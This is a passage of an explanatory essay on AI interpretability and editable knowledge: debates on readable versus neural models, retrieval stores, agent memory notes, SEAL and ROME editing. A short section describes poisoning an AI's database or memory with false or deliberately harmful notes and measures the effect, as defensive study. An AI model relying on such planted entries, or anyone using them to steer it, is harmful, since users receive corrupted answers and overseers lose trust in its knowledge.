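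A wrong label also leads to wrong corrections. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot builds its own map, and its software attaches the name "pharmacy" to a cupboard where nurses collect medicine. When the real pharmacy moves to floor 5, a technician updates the "pharmacy" entry to match. The change carries through to everything that depends on that entry, so the robot now looks for the cupboard on the wrong floor.

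### McDermott's advice about names

The AI researcher Drew McDermott had complained about this decades earlier in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), where he criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and is likely to mislead himself more than anyone. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 performs some part of understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the passage in a lecture, listing the lure of such "wishful mnemonics" among the fallacies of AI (Mitchell, 2022).

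McDermott worried about names for abilities and Wentworth about names for things in the world, but renaming is a good test of both kinds of name. Someone scrambles an item's name, and an inspector tries to work out what the item stands for. If the inspector succeeds, the model itself contains enough to identify the item; otherwise, the name was the only evidence.

In the discussion of his post, Wentworth said that large programs written by people are hard to interpret for the same reason, since their variables drift away from what they supposedly represent. He said many common bugs are cases of this, and he thinks the problem is much worse in a machine-generated program of the same size.

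One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that neural networks are hard to read because they are learned. If engineers chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match, a network would be readable too. On this view, the logical and causal models that people call readable are readable because they weren't learned from data. This is right, and it explains why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. But it doesn't help anyone who wants an explicit model to compete with a modern network, because people would have to write the whole model by hand. Wentworth therefore insists on comparing learned models with other learned models.

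Another commenter pointed out that labels often come with the data. If a program fits a causal graph to weather records with a column called "rain", the rain node gets its name from the people who recorded the data, and removing that name discards real information. This is a fair point about measured quantities, but a large learned model also needs variables for things nobody recorded, and those come without labels.

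### Five parameters or a trillion

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who often makes the same argument, agreed with the substance of Wentworth's post but thought its title too strong. He thinks it plausible that a probabilistic program, which represents uncertain causes and their effects, can solve a problem with far fewer unlabelled parameters than deep learning needs. If the program needs 5 parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, the program is obviously more interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the program may still be more interpretable in a literal sense, but basically neither model is interpretable.

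A model with 5,000 parameters is a thousand times larger than one with 5, and a model with a quadrillion parameters is a thousand times larger than one with a trillion. At one second per parameter, a person could read the two small models in 5 seconds and 83 minutes, while the two large ones would take about 32,000 years and 32 million years. The difference in size should therefore matter a great deal to someone choosing between the small models, but nobody could finish inspecting either of the large ones by hand.

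Byrnes expects useful explicit models to be large because they would have to contain so much. His examples include the fact that tires are usually black, the rule that it is gauche to wear white after Labor Day, and the hunch that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality might help solve some type of mathematics problem. He doubts that anyone could name such items automatically. It isn't clear what English label would fit an intuition that the physicist Ed Witten uses when he thinks about mathematics, or one that Martin Luther King used when he wrote a speech. Byrnes argued elsewhere that without names, a record that one numbered node influences another with weight 0.034 is as hard to understand as any entry in a matrix.

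Another participant doubted that M would be much smaller. A probabilistic program that can grow with its data tends to need about as many parameters as a network. It can work with far fewer if its designers already understand the process, as physicists do in some experiments, or if the data are so noisy that little more can be learned from them. Neither condition holds for general knowledge of the world.

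All of these comparisons are based on the size of the whole model. A technician who wants to correct the pharmacy's floor needs to read only the items that bear on it, so a huge model might still be manageable if those items stay few and easy to find as the model grows. Byrnes's argument gives no reason to think they will or won't.

### Blaming the domain

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues against blaming matrices, the large grids of numbers in which networks store their weights, for how hard networks are to read. 1a3orn thinks any other learning system trained on all human text until it predicted the next word as well as GPT-4 would obviously be no simpler inside. Image networks build up from detectors for lines and curves to detectors for eyes and faces, but text covers everything that exists, might exist or could not exist. 1a3orn argues that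 whatever predicts text well therefore has to represent an understanding of the whole world, which will be large and hard to read in any format.

1a3orn also argues that matrices are the most readable of the systems known to produce general intelligence. In a brain, neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a single connection takes a lot of work. A network's weights are a digital file that anyone with access can copy, and its layers compute in a fixed order. Being easier to read than a brain doesn't make a network as readable as a rule base, but 1a3orn argues that nobody has built a rule base that can do what brains and large networks do.

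An interpretability researcher agreed that readable alternatives are probably a dead end, but objected to the suggestion that the structure of neural networks isn't part of the problem. The researcher called trained networks "weird and cursed". They are full of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, and they contain confused representations that mislead the people studying them. 1a3orn conceded that the post had made the problem sound too easy.

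Another commenter offered a thought experiment that separates the effect of the subject matter from the effect of how the knowledge is arranged. In it, a vast number of skilled programmers write a chatbot as capable as ChatGPT entirely in Python, with neat, well-commented code. It plays chess with a chess engine and does algebra with an algebra package. The code includes a giant list of facts, one of which is that penguins live in Antarctica. If somebody changes "Antarctica" to "Canada" in that entry, penguins appear in the program's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. Asked about the traditional Canadian diet, it replies that people probably ate penguin, but that it has no documented examples.

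This imaginary program covers the same domain as the network and is at least as big, yet a person can correct it. If such a program is possible, the domain explains why a good model has to be large, but not why it should be hard to correct. The commenter doesn't know whether such a program is possible, and asks whether an algorithm could write the code, since people would take far too long.

### A readable equivalent that nobody can find

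One commenter argued that if interpretability researchers can in principle turn a network into a more abstract description of what it does, then that description is a readable system with the same abilities, and it makes sense to wish that people had built it directly. 1a3orn replied that such a system could exist without anyone being able to find it.

The reply rests on the fact that any ReLU network is exactly equivalent to some decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a network with one input x and two ReLUs can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The equivalent tree's first question is whether x is above 0. If not, the output is 0. If so, the second question is whether x is above 1, and the output is 1 if it is and x if it isn't. The tree shows that the network outputs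 x limited to the range 0 to 1, which is much harder to see from the formula.

Each unit can be on or off, so a network with k units has up to 2^k combinations, and the tree may need a branch for each. With two units there are at most four combinations, one of which never occurs here. With 300 units the limit is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real networks don't reach the limit, but many of their trees would still be far too large to read. 1a3orn also doubts that anyone could find such a tree with methods designed for trees, and says that for many tasks the sun would cool first.

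A defender of hand-built systems accepted the point about learning with decision trees but not the whole argument. Tree-learning methods would also take far too long to discover a good way to evaluate chess positions, yet programmers wrote what were essentially decision trees for this by hand, and these worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. So people who understand a subject can find readable structures that a blind search would miss, though slowly. The defender expects that this approach would have kept improving without neural networks, which is hard to test.

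Gradient descent finds the network's algorithm blindly, so finding it takes no more computation than a training run. But gradient descent finds the algorithm in the form of weights, and nobody knows how much work it would take to turn those into something readable.

### What structure saves an inspector

In the best reply to Wentworth, a commenter argued that more structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and less for an inspector to search. An AI system built on a big Bayes net (a graph of probabilities like the sprinkler example) reaches its answers with a known inference algorithm that combines many local constraints, while a neural network can carry out almost any computation its size permits. This argument is about what the model can do and does not address what its nodes mean.

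In the sprinkler graph, for example, the only arrow into slipperiness comes from the wet sidewalk. Once someone knows whether the sidewalk is wet, learning the season or the weather cannot change the chance that it is slippery. A reader can be certain of this even if the labels are scrambled. To show the same thing about two features of a neural network, a researcher would have to rule out every other path between them, and there are a great many because each unit in one layer typically connects to every unit in the next.

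Wentworth partly accepted this. He said it would be a huge advance in interpretability to find that a neural network was internally running a known inference algorithm on a big Bayes net, even if no one understood the Bayes net itself. Anyone who uses a Bayes net directly, he said, already has that knowledge. But he added that without the inference algorithm, a Bayes net has basically the same structure as a neural network, since both are circuits that limit which parts can affect which.

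The benefit also shrinks as the explicit language becomes more expressive. Wentworth remarked to another critic that one could write an entire deep learning system in a logical language if nothing else worked. A designer who wants the structure to rule out some computations has to choose a language that can't express them, which may make the system less capable.

Another commenter thought that large readable models already exist. The Unity game engine is a configurable model of the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan is a model of optics, and GLEAMviz simulates how diseases spread across the world. No single person may understand any of them in full, but people built them and keep improving them as they learn more. Byrnes replied that he did not dispute this as a comparison with neural networks, but wanted to know whether either kind of model would be readable by the time it was as capable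 as a person.

These examples refute the claim, made in the same discussion, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes agreed that the claim was an exaggeration. But scientists had worked out equations for the subjects that Unity and RenderMan describe before anyone wrote the code, and programmers could use those equations to decide how to divide the work, whereas nobody has equations for etiquette. The commenter also admitted in 2022 that program synthesis, in which software rather than a person writes the program, was still at an early stage. Language models now write large programs, so researchers can measure how readable those programs are.

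### A fair example or a lucky one

In a later exchange, Byrnes and another researcher, Mayer, discussed modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Researchers had found that a small network trained on such sums learned to do them with Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Roughly, the network treats each number as an angle. On the dial, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, which add up to 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A Python programmer would just write (9 + 5) % 12. Mayer argued that the network's method would be harder to understand than this even if someone copied it out in Python.

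Byrnes thought the example was unrepresentative because the Python version has no unlabelled parameters, and any system that accomplishes something in the real world will need some. He proposed comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of 5 million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names. He said the Python is obviously less inscrutable, but the difference isn't huge.

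Mayer answered that Python has other advantages. It is easier to prove things about a program than about a network, and software could rewrite the code to be easier to understand without changing what it does. Byrnes replied that rewriting would only get the code from "even more inscrutable" to "inscrutable", because the visual world is complicated and no program that captures it can be arbitrarily simple. He also argued that no one can prove what a system will do in the real world, since the real world is not part of the proof.

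Byrnes's comparison is more realistic for a large model of the world, although he made up its numbers. But Mayer's example weakens the idea that the domain alone makes a model hard to read. Both methods in it do addition on a clock correctly, but gradient descent produced one that suits networks, while people chose one that is easier for people. Some of the difficulty of reading a large network may therefore come from how it was trained, and building the model differently should remove that part.

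### The shortest description of the world

In *Research Agenda* (2025), alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes to build a world model in a symbolic language, without an agent attached. Reading it would be about as hard as understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. That is a lot of work, but people know how to do both.

The argument starts from the premise that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They therefore understand a body in terms of its organs, an organ in terms of its cells, or a program in terms of its functions. Ruthenis concludes that one can describe the world in "locally simple" steps, each simple to anyone who has understood the earlier ones. This is supposed to be a fact about the world and not just about human minds, because once we know the state of the larger whole, learning about one of its small parts gives us little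 more information about the others.

Ruthenis then argues that the shortest complete description of a large body of data would have this structure, because it would record anything that several parts have in common only once, at a higher level. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 rooms on 10 floors, and a model already contains each room's floor. Recording separately whether the robot can reach each room takes 1,000 bits, one yes or no per room. Recording which floors the lift stops at takes 10 bits, and the rule stops[floor[room]] takes 144 bits (18 characters at 8 bits each), for a total of 154. A program looking for the shortest description would therefore find the rule that the robot needs when its pharmacy moves, and a technician would only have to change the pharmacy's floor.

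Ruthenis would measure a description's length in a language that people know, such as Python, because a short description is no use if it is in a language nobody can read. Python might be a poor language for describing the world, and the shortest description might begin by defining a better one. But it would have to define the new terms in as little Python as possible. Defining them with a neural network would make the description much longer, because every weight would add to its length. Ruthenis therefore expects a chain of simple definitions. A reader could pick any part of the model, follow its definitions back to ordinary Python, and then work forward again.

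Symbolic systems have a poor record at learning, and Ruthenis accepts the usual explanation that searching for the right symbolic structure is very hard. The plan requires only the result to be symbolic, so the process that finds it could use any method, including neural networks. An earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argued that capable AI systems will tend to store their world models in consistent formats because many parts of the system need access to them. Researchers who worked out the format could then read everything at once. The post admitted that experiments on the language models of the time had not found such a unified store.

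### Noise, Wikipedia and riding a bicycle

Cole Wyeth notes in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) that a description compressed as far as possible looks like noise, because any pattern left in it would allow further compression. He speculates that even an elegant learning algorithm would eventually turn itself into something that looks like noise from the outside.

In the hospital example, the shortest version of the rule is s[f[r]], which saves 11 characters by removing every word that made it readable. Compression would remove comments and helpful repetition too, so readers would have to work out what the symbols stand for, as Wentworth said. It can also join things that ought to stay separate. If the pharmacy and the pathology lab happen to keep the same long timetable, the shortest description stores it once, and an edit to the pharmacy's hours changes the lab's as well.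 Ruthenis expects some of these problems and thinks practical adjustments could deal with them. They probably could restore names to a hundred rules, but Byrnes asked whether they could do so for a model of the whole world.

A commenter on the plan raised a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006. Roughly, any computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself, where a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Capable predictors therefore have to be long. Ruthenis replied that long things can be well organised. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to keep in mind, but people use it easily because they look up only what they want. This seems to be the right answer, because the theorem limits how short a predictor can be and not how its parts fit together. But the reply doesn't show that a learned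 model would be organised like Wikipedia, which millions of editors work to keep readable.

Ruthenis's main evidence that readable world models are possible is the claim that a human world model is symbolically readable to the mind that contains it. One critic found this very obviously false. People who can ride a bicycle or touch-type can't read off how they do it. If they could, they would have much less trouble doing familiar tasks with the other hand. If people could read their own vision, learning to paint would not take so long. Nearly everyone can spot an ungrammatical sentence in their own language, but they usually have to be taught the rules of its grammar.

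*Limits to legibility* describes the same division in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, and it could output that part of its reasoning as a list of board positions. But it estimates how promising each position is with a neural network whose output depends on a huge number of past games. The list would therefore explain part of AlphaGo's reasoning but not the most important part. People's reasoning similarly combines steps they can describe with intuitions they can't.

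Ruthenis partly anticipated this, writing in a footnote that human world models are "symbolic enough", even if some parts are accessible only through intuition. A model that people understood as well as they understand their own knowledge would suffice. That is a reasonable goal, but it weakens the argument that human minds prove such a model is possible. The readable part of a human mind works together with a large unreadable part, so we have no example of a mind that does well with the readable part alone. Minsky's suspicion that people know their own minds only through simplified models supports this objection.

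The plan also has no known method behind it. A commenter who had worked on program induction, or inferring programs from data, thought the plan would require a major revolution in that field, or even a complete solution. Researchers in the field have suggested hierarchical representations for decades and already use neural networks to guide their searches, so neither idea gives Ruthenis an advantage. Ruthenis replied that a problem can look impossible from the wrong field, just as travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding before cars existed. The commenter agreed that this sometimes happens but couldn't see what the new approach was, and Ruthenis offered to explain further in private. Ruthenis divides the work into three problems and describes one, assembling suitable data, as basically untouched.

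### Degree or kind

Wentworth is right about grounding, the link between an item and the thing it stands for. When a machine has learned the model, someone has to check this link whether the item is a node or a neuron. His title makes a broader claim, which he partly withdrew when he agreed that a known inference algorithm saves an inspector a step. One participant in the discussion concluded that learned probabilistic models and neural networks differ mostly in degree, and that it isn't clear whether the difference is large. Another thought explicit models were more interpretable but guessed that the gain would be small. By this guess, if getting from today's networks to a model that people could safely trust with critical decisions takes 1,000 units of work, turning the network into a somewhat smaller Bayes net with a good description on every node might account for 1 to 5 of them.

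It is also a guess about understanding a whole system well enough to trust it, which is much harder than correcting one belief. For a single correction, the difference can be in kind, not just degree. The water plant's module can list everything that depended on "valve open", even after somebody has renamed every item, while a neural network has no such list. The technician still has to find out that k7 stands for the valve, perhaps by closing the valve and watching which item changes, but doesn't have to identify the rest of the model first.

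This advantage depends on each belief having few links. If a learned graph connects nearly every node to nearly every other with a small weight, withdrawing k7 would slightly alter almost every other node, and the list of what depended on it would include them all.

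## The case for keeping correctable knowledge outside the weights

Correcting Napoleon's date of birth may also mean correcting his age at Waterloo, but not much more, because few other facts depend on it. The fact that everyone has a mother, on the other hand, bears on almost any sentence about a family. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distinction to decide where a language model should keep what it learns. It leaves general knowledge in the weights because that knowledge helps with many different sentences. It moves a particular date, place or name to a database, because such a fact rarely helps with any other sentence and a network has to be trained on it many times before memorising it.

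Supporters of the third view of how to make beliefs correctable leave language, skill and intuition in the weights, and put the facts and lessons that someone may want to change in an external store. This store is a database, document collection or notes file that the network consults and that people can edit separately. The hospital's robot might use a network to understand "take this to the pharmacy" and a table to find the pharmacy's floor. Supporters accept Byrnes's point that nobody could label a physicist's hunches, and they ask for labels only for things people already have names for.

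### Retrieval from a collection that people can edit

The most familiar design adds a store to a language model that somebody has already trained. Engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it works in four steps:

1. An engineer divides a collection, such as a hospital's manuals and directories, into short passages.
2. When a question arrives, a search program ranks the passages by the words they share with it, or by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
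3. The program copies the best few passages into the model's prompt.
4. The model writes an answer with those passages in view.

To correct a fact, someone edits the passage, and the next search brings up the new version without any retraining. But the weights still contain whatever the model learned in training, so the system has two records of the same fact. Deleting a passage therefore doesn't make the model forget what it said. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, the conference version of the same work, point out that a RAG model typically falls back on its weights when the collection doesn't cover a question.

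A correction can also fail if the old version stays in the collection. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this with a list of numbered statements in which later ones replace earlier ones on the same subject. One statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer in the test is Kyd. For 74 questions about replaced statements, they showed a model the latest statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, went from 74 correct answers to 33. Qwen3, with 14 billion, went from 74 to 65. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the obsolete answer.

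Beaumarchais did write the play, and many of the other obsolete statements were also true. The models may have returned to the old answer because their weights favoured it, because they could see it in the prompt, or both. The weights alone didn't cause the errors, since both models answered every question correctly when they couldn't see the obsolete statement. This suggests that editing a network's documents can overrule its weights, although the prompt had told the models to trust the statements over ordinary knowledge. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and the larger one made far fewer errors.

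When the search program could copy up to 512 tokens (word fragments) into the prompt instead of 64, Qwen2.5's accuracy on a set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the prompt contained the latest statement every time.

A truth maintenance system would have marked the old statement "out", and it would never have reached the model. Poikarayil and colleagues similarly recommend marking replaced entries as inactive while keeping a record of where they came from. This is easy enough when two entries plainly concern the same fact, but harder when a change affects something nobody mentioned. For example, if a user moves from Leeds to Lisbon, a note about their dentist is probably out of date too.

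*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested cases of this kind with 400 everyday scenarios, some with histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in questions, and they struggled to recognise when a change in one part of a user's life should invalidate related memories. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tested four language models and six agents with long-term memory. The models frequently reused obsolete information, and the agents did only a little better. Storing beliefs as readable text makes each one easy to change, but a document collection doesn't record which beliefs depend on which, so the network has to infer these dependencies each time.

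### Models that look facts up instead of memorising them

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the second record of facts, the one in the model's weights. The training procedure for their Limited Memory Language Models supplies specific facts from a database, so it puts little pressure on the models to store those facts in their weights.

They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769. They used these examples, after filtering out the worst, to train a smaller model that marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, along with a version of the text that contains a lookup before each fact:

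Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

A language model then trains on this text by predicting each token from those before it. The quantity that training reduces is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎),

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gives it, and mₜ is 0 for values that came from the database and 1 for nearly everything else. The date appears twice in the example. The first copy has m = 0, so a wrong guess there changes no weights. The second copy does count, but the model can get it right by copying the first. What the model has to learn is when to look something up and what to ask for.

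To look up a fact, the model writes a marker followed by an entity and a relation. Software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text, and the model continues from there. If nothing matches closely enough, the lookup fails visibly. An inspector can read both the query and the result, and can correct a fact by changing one value in the database.

Zhao and colleagues tested forgetting on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The aim is to remove 5% of the material so thoroughly that a statistical test can't distinguish the result from a model that never saw it. They deleted the entries, which were stored outside the weights. This met the standard and left the model's other abilities intact. NPO, the best method that forgets by further training, damaged those abilities.

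The weights still contain some facts. With its database switched off, a model with 382 million weights correctly completed 38.5% of a set of factual statements, compared with 58.1% with the database on and 52% for an ordinary model of the same size. Some of the 38.5% may be guesses based on the statements' wording. In a test of biographies, switching off the database reduced the share of claims supported by a trusted source from 31.9% to 12.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's 14%.

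In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted one fact at a time, under all the names they knew for it, then asked the model about it with the database on and with it off. In 12,228 such tests, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights only 0.11% of the time. With the database on, how often it gave the deleted answer depended on what else the database contained. Correct answers fell from about 46% to 1% with the database that Zhao and colleagues had released, but only from about 33% to 14% with one that Raeesi and Roed had filled with near-duplicates. If someone deletes the capital of the United States from the second database, for example, the search still finds an entry giving Washington, D.C. as the seat of the United States government.

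The remaining entry still supports the answer, as the inspector's report does in the water plant. The truth maintenance module lists such support, but an administrator of this database has to think of every entry that might lead to the same answer. These tests also involve only deletion, so they don't show whether a model given a new birth date for Napoleon would give a new age for him at Waterloo.

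The database format also limits what people can correct. It can hold "Pharmacy, floor, 3" but not the rule that the robot can reach any room on a floor where the lift stops. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the format so that an entry's value can be any short piece of text, with a link to its source document. When the model needs a fact, the software finds the entry whose stored numbers are most similar to the model's activations at that point, rather than using a text request.

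This worked much better. A model with 360 million weights answered 21.7% of a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 0.5% for the same model without its store. The 21.7% score is higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model of 2025. But inspectors can no longer read the model's query, only what it retrieved. On a test about obscure people and things, most of the model's errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and those are the errors a readable query would have helped with most.

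### Agents that learn by writing notes

People also want to correct the lessons a model learns from experience, such as which software command fails on large files. An agent (a language model that carries out tasks over many steps) can write such lessons in a file and read them before its next task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) divides this work among three copies of one model. The first attempts the task and records which existing lessons helped or misled it. The second studies the attempt and draws new lessons. The third turns these into short notes, which ordinary code adds to the file. Each note has an ID number and counts of how often it helped and how often it did harm.

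A person or the agent can correct a lesson by editing or deleting its note. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts could remove outdated notes, but they leave that for future work and test only whether the notes help. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that use apps such as email, the notes raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score was still 57.2% when the agent had no answer key and could learn only from signals such as whether its code ran.

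Keeping the notes separate makes them easier for people to correct, and it also helped the agent perform better. In an earlier method, a language model rewrote the whole file after each task. At one point it compressed 18,282 tokens of notes into 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own system with and without separate updates. Rewriting everything raised the average on the standard AppWorld tasks from 53.3% to 56.9%, while adding notes one by one raised it to 70.3%.

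The quality of the notes depends on the evidence behind them. In FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial reports, the model scored 70.7% without notes. Taking notes during the test raised its score to 76.7% when it learned the right answer after each question, but lowered it to 67.3% when it never learned the right answers. FiNER questions have no equivalent of a crash in AppWorld, which can show that a lesson is wrong.

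According to *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), lessons an agent writes one after another also accumulate mistakes, even when each one helps with the task that prompted it, and broad lessons do the most harm. For example, "use the passenger lift" is riskier than "use the passenger lift while the freight lift is under repair". In *Hippo* (2026), an agent that kept adding notes improved at first, then declined until it did worse than an agent with no memory. Merging overlapping notes and stating when each one applied improved results. Minsky's complaint about growing rule bases seems to apply to notes in English too.

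*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong note can still influence an agent after the note is deleted. Suppose the robot's notes say that the freight lift is broken when it isn't. The robot uses the passenger lift for a week and logs its successful deliveries by that route. It then reads the log and writes a new note that deliveries go by the passenger lift. If a technician deletes the first note, the log and the second note remain. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this pattern, though these don't prove that one caused the other.

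The study compared four kinds of memory in three simulated settings: household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. An agent could store records of what it did, lessons drawn from those records, or both. In the fourth design, it stored only the records, wrote fresh guidance for each task when that seemed useful, and threw the guidance away afterwards. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that agents completed, averaged over three language models.

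| What the agent keeps | Household tasks | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5 | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| Lessons | 73.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 |
| Records and lessons | 70.2 | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| Records | 74.0 | 48.0 | 38.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 82.7 | 51.2 | 45.8 |

On average, stored lessons were better than no memory, and records alone were better still. But the effect of adding lessons to the records varied by model. It hurt two models and helped the third, Gemma 4, in two of the three settings. The records-only design is awkward for the mixed view because it keeps no list of lessons that anyone could correct. A person who disagrees with the agent's guidance has to go through the records that produced it.

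Another remedy, suggested by truth maintenance, is to record which notes the agent read before each task and which tasks each new note came from. A program could then find every task and note that a bad note might have affected. It would find too many, because an agent reads many notes that don't affect what it does, and the file doesn't show which ones did. Other designers try to keep bad notes out. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) stores only what it has verified by successfully running a tool. New notes can also displace useful older ones, according to *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), where protecting notes with a reliable history cut the average loss on earlier tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

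### Studying for the exam

Researchers at MIT took the opposite approach with SEAL. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL as a way for a model to update its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes down several implications of it. A training program then adjusts the weights to make those written implications more likely, and the model has to answer questions without the passage. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares this to a student who writes notes in class and studies them before an exam.

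The model also learns to write better training material. It writes five versions of each passage, and the program trains a separate copy of the model on each version and tests it. The program then trains the model to write more like the version that gave the best result. Training and testing each copy takes 30 to 45 seconds, which is slower than editing a line in a file.

Before any training on the passage, the model (Qwen2.5 again) answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on implications it wrote without practice raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing them, the model reached 47%, slightly better than with implications written by the much stronger GPT-4.1. When training covered 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%.

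Writing out a passage's implications is a direct attempt to update related beliefs along with the new one. If the passage reported that the pharmacy had moved to floor 5, a good set of implications would mention that the freight lift no longer reaches it. Retrieval systems usually don't work out such implications until someone asks a question. SEAL's knowledge is also available without a search, so a search program can't overlook it.

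But the readable text controls the model only during training. An inspector can check the implications before then, which is the last chance to remove one cleanly. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't change the weights, so correcting a mistake takes another round of training or a return to a saved copy of the old weights. As the model studied one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, as expected from the arithmetic of overlapping keys. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the decline to the lack of any check on whether an edit damages earlier knowledge, and adds a check that can reject or shrink an edit. Other methods change a single chosen fact in the weights and try to leave the rest unchanged.

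### False entries and hidden reasoning

A store that people can easily correct is also easy to corrupt. Feldman and colleagues found that their model rarely misused a fact once it had retrieved it, which helps when the fact is correct. In the test with Beaumarchais and Kyd, both models gave the false answer every time when they were given only the false statement. They had been instructed to do so, but training teaches a lookup model to follow what it retrieves in the same way. Raeesi and Roed conclude that the administrator of the database largely controls what such a model forgets. By the same reasoning, anyone who gains access to the database can change the facts the model relies on.

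Occasional bad notes do less damage on average. Zhang and colleagues instructed the copy that draws lessons to write harmful ones. Harmful notes at every step cut accuracy on FiNER from 78.3% to 66.7%, which is worse than having no notes. At every fifth step, they cut it only to 76.1%, and at every hundredth step the effect almost disappeared. But an average over many questions would not reveal a planted note that ruined one important answer.

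Readable entries also don't explain how the network uses them. *Reglos* (2026) describes an assistant that remembers things about its user. The largest share of the memory errors that researchers traced came from decisions the model made when it already had the evidence, so better storage or search would not have prevented them. If the robot's table gives the right floor for the pharmacy and the right stops for the lift, but the robot still waits at the lift, the mistake is in the weights. A technician could also move that step into the store by writing an explicit rule. Doing this for every step would turn the mixed system into the large explicit model that Wentworth and Byrnes doubt anyone could read.

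### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of explicit models, people who expect such models to become unreadable, and supporters of the mixed view give different answers to five questions:

1. Do corrections carry through? If changing one fact in the weights also changes what follows from it, there is less reason to keep facts anywhere else. If it doesn't, an external store helps only when something reliable draws the consequences.
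2. Can researchers read and repair trained networks? Minsky's problem of opacity suggests that they will struggle. 1a3orn considers matrices more readable than any other known basis for general intelligence.
3. Do people find and fix more errors in readable systems? The technicians in the hospital and the water plant always find the right entry, but real ones may overlook it or trust a misleading label.
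4. Do learned programs stay readable? Ruthenis expects a well-organised model that people could study like a large codebase, while Byrnes expects a huge number of items without names. Moving facts about Napoleon into a database doesn't settle this, because a world model also has to represent how things change.
5. What does readability cost? The mixed view assumes that a network can give up its specific facts cheaply but not its skills. If skills turn out to be cheap to write down as well, the case for a fully explicit model is much stronger.

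## Whether changing a fact in the weights changes what follows from it

Suppose the robot's network has learned from past trips that the pharmacy is on floor 3, and the pharmacy then moves to floor 5, where the freight lift doesn't stop. Retraining a large network from scratch to correct one fact is far too expensive, so a developer can instead use model editing, which changes a small share of the weights so that the network gives a new answer on a chosen fact. Researchers can usually get the new answer, but they have had much less success in getting the network to change its other answers to match, such as whether the robot can reach the pharmacy on the freight lift.

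### How ROME rewrites a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Space Needle, city, Seattle. They first looked for the part of the network that supplies the object, using a procedure called causal tracing:

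1. Give the network "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations. It answers "Seattle".
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The network will probably get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one place in the network. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which works on one token at a time. In a test of 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward module's contribution there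 recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the network has read the subject's name.

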